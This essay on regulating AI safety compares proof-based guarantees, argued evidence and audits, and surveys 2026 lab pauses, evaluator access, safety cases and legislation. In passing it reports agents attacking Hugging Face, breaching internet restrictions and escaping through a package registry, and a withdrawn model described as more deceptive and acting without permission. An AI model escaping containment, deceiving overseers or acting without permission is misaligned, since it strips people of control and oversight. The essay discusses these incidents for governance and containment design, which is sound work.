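Tegmark wants governments to treat AI as they treat medicines and aircraft, with safety standards that companies must meet before selling a product. He expects this to favour tool AI, built for a particular purpose and kept under human control, because it could meet the standards sooner than general AI. He also argues that the United States and China each have a selfish reason to adopt such standards, since neither government wants to lose control of an AI built at home. On that view, the two countries could take the first steps without a treaty.

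Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a simple loop turns a tool into an agent is weaker if the law forbids the loop, but only where somebody can detect it. Limiting what a system can do also has some technical support. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) describes general AI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and recommends research on systems that lack one of the three. A self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and highly intelligent at its task, but the paper describes the risk of losing control of it as negligible because it could do nothing else.

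### Where common rules break down

A voluntary rule can fail as soon as one company leaves, and Amodei himself argues that a single company's retreat from its commitments is enough to endanger the public. A binding rule can miss the most capable systems if it covers only sales. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A laboratory could then use its best model privately to build the next one, and a gatekeeper required only for products on sale would not check that work.

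Foreign rivals are a harder problem. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that technical solutions aren't enough unless people implement them globally. Amodei proposes blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, so that American companies have enough of a lead to be cautious. If rules set them back three months a year relative to China, a twelve-month lead would last four years. This could provide useful time, but it makes an agreement harder to reach, because the controls are aimed at the government whose cooperation Amodei eventually wants. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

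Even a government with complete control over its own companies couldn't sensibly require a proof that a general assistant is safe, because nobody knows how to produce such a proof. The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from leading laboratories. It lists guaranteed safety by design as one of six research topics in building AI systems, and quantitative and formal verification as one of four in checking them, without ranking either above the other topics. Song and colleagues write that current methods can't provide strong assurances about how frontier systems behave, though guarantees can cover some modules of a system.

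So a law that required such proof today would work as a ban. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI could reasonably argue that a ban lasting until somebody supplies the proof would give companies a strong reason to fund the missing science. But governments and customers want general AI, and I expect they would weaken the standard long before the science was ready. European railway regulators already accept testing in place of proof, even though their problem is much easier.

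### What developers had to show in late 2026

Without a proof, developers can offer argued evidence or process assurance. Argued evidence must persuade a person that a system is safe, using test results, reasoning and perhaps some proofs. Process assurance shows that a company took certain steps, such as hiring an auditor or writing a risk assessment, but a company can take all of them and still build a dangerous model.

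OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also cites early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might cross its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems and tested them with attacks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

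In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company paused training on its most capable models. It also scrapped the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

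Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, a six-week delay leaves a company's AI able to do tasks about a fifth shorter than it otherwise could. Laboratories are evidently willing to give up noticeable capability for safety when they are worried enough. But they spent the time on monitoring, containment and alignment, and each company judged for itself when it had done enough.

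Outside evaluators could make that judgement easier to trust. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like access". Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

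Embedded evaluators would do by inspection much of what Ammann wants certificates to do. They can also notice a careless shortcut that nobody thought to rule out in a specification. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators can check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. But everyone outside the company then has to trust the evaluators. That may be acceptable between two American companies, but the United States and China are unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their best laboratories, so certificates would be more valuable between the two countries.

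Amodei's November outline would turn much of this into law. Developers would have to assess risks before training models or using them internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors, and the government could block further training if capabilities got ahead of safeguards. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days on its own. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Common Dreams quotes critics who think the proposals would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

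OpenAI's proposals come closest to Dalrymple's idea that developers should have to make a positive case. In September OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning that treat safety cases, of the kind Waymo makes for its cars, as an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI admitted that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI's own committees oversee these decisions.

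On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company gave the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

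Perplexity is currently a poor basis for an agreement between rivals. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. In principle, a cryptographic certificate could solve this last problem by proving that a particular model got a particular score on an agreed text. The companies would still have to agree on which score is dangerous.

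Governments have mostly asked for less than this. In September, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. Illinois has put audits into state law. An audit is only as demanding as the standard the auditor applies, and no standard yet exists for proving a frontier model safe.

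The EU's AI Act has more force. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, impose fines and, as a last resort, restrict or recall the model. These powers apply to American and Chinese companies that want European customers, but not to models they use only at home. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an example of how a company responds to such laws, documents procedures for identifying and reducing risks and draws on general risk-management standards. It applies to models OpenAI has released, but to internal ones only in some cases.

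None of these measures requires a proof.

| Measure | What the developer has to show | Kind of assurance | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pauses and delays | Safeguards that satisfy the company itself | Argued evidence | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | That it follows its stated practices | Mostly process | Voluntary |
| Amodei's November outline | Risk assessments, test results and adequate safeguards | Process and argued evidence | Proposal |
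| OpenAI's safety cases | That the risk is acceptable at each stage | Argued evidence | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Process | Voluntary |
| Illinois's law | That it has undergone an audit | Process | State law |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Evaluations, risk reduction and incident reports | Process, with some argued evidence | EU law |

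### Rules for barriers

The middle claim needs rules about the software around a model, and OpenAI has already described where one could suitably apply. It now thinks companies should train frontier models without live internet access. It enforces this with sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers, and tests them by having teams of its strongest models try to get out. Engineers can state the required property in one sentence: no message from the training cluster may reach the internet. The barrier's function is fixed, like that of the sealed compartment in the HACMS helicopter.

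A regulator could require proofs for a few such components, starting with the software that isolates agents and the devices that control traffic out of the cluster. July's escape through the package registry shows that the rule has to cover every route out, including exceptions made for convenience. Laboratories could share the verified components, as aircraft makers share safety information. A company that had already given up live internet access would lose little more performance by complying, so it would have little reason to cheat.

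Rules for power stations, water systems and DNA synthesisers would also support the middle claim. They largely avoid the problem of foreign rivals, because a gate there works against anybody's AI. Britain could require its grid operators to install one without any other government's agreement. The operators would face higher costs and might waste some electricity, but domestic law could impose the same duty on all of them.

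Safety cases could bring such proofs into use without a new law, because a developer can include a proof as evidence, much as aviation rules allow. But the regulator or reviewer would have to give the proof enough credit to justify its cost, since most companies would choose a month of red-teaming if it counted for as much.

### Rules for models

For the broad claim to hold, the law would have to limit the probability of serious harm from a model, and developers would have to show that a model meets that limit before using it, even internally. The rule would also have to bind Chinese developers, and each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

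The American bill closest to this is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of three serious proposals that Hashim and colleagues describe. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which puts the burden on developers, as Dalrymple wants. But the regulator would base its decision on evaluations, which he and his co-authors consider inadequate on their own.

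Anthropic's draft bill from October put the burden in nearly the opposite place. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A developer could therefore release a model even if nobody knew whether it was dangerous.

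President Trump could also veto any strong bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If all of them voted to override, the bill's supporters would still need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

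An agreed slowdown might be easier to obtain than a requirement for proof, and it would make guaranteed-safe designs somewhat more competitive. Suppose each generation of AI takes four months to build and can do tasks twice as long as the last. A 90-day wait between generations would stretch the doubling time to about seven months. A design a year behind could then do tasks about 30% as long as the leader's, instead of 12.5%. The real gain would be smaller, because Amodei's waiting period restricts only the use of new models to improve later ones, and other research would continue.

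A slowdown also gives every other approach to safety more time. Amodei wants to use it for alignment, interpretability and more testing, and that work could weaken the demand for guarantees. The broad bet gains from a slowdown only if its supporters use the time to produce a specification and a world model for general AI that a regulator could adopt, and neither exists yet.
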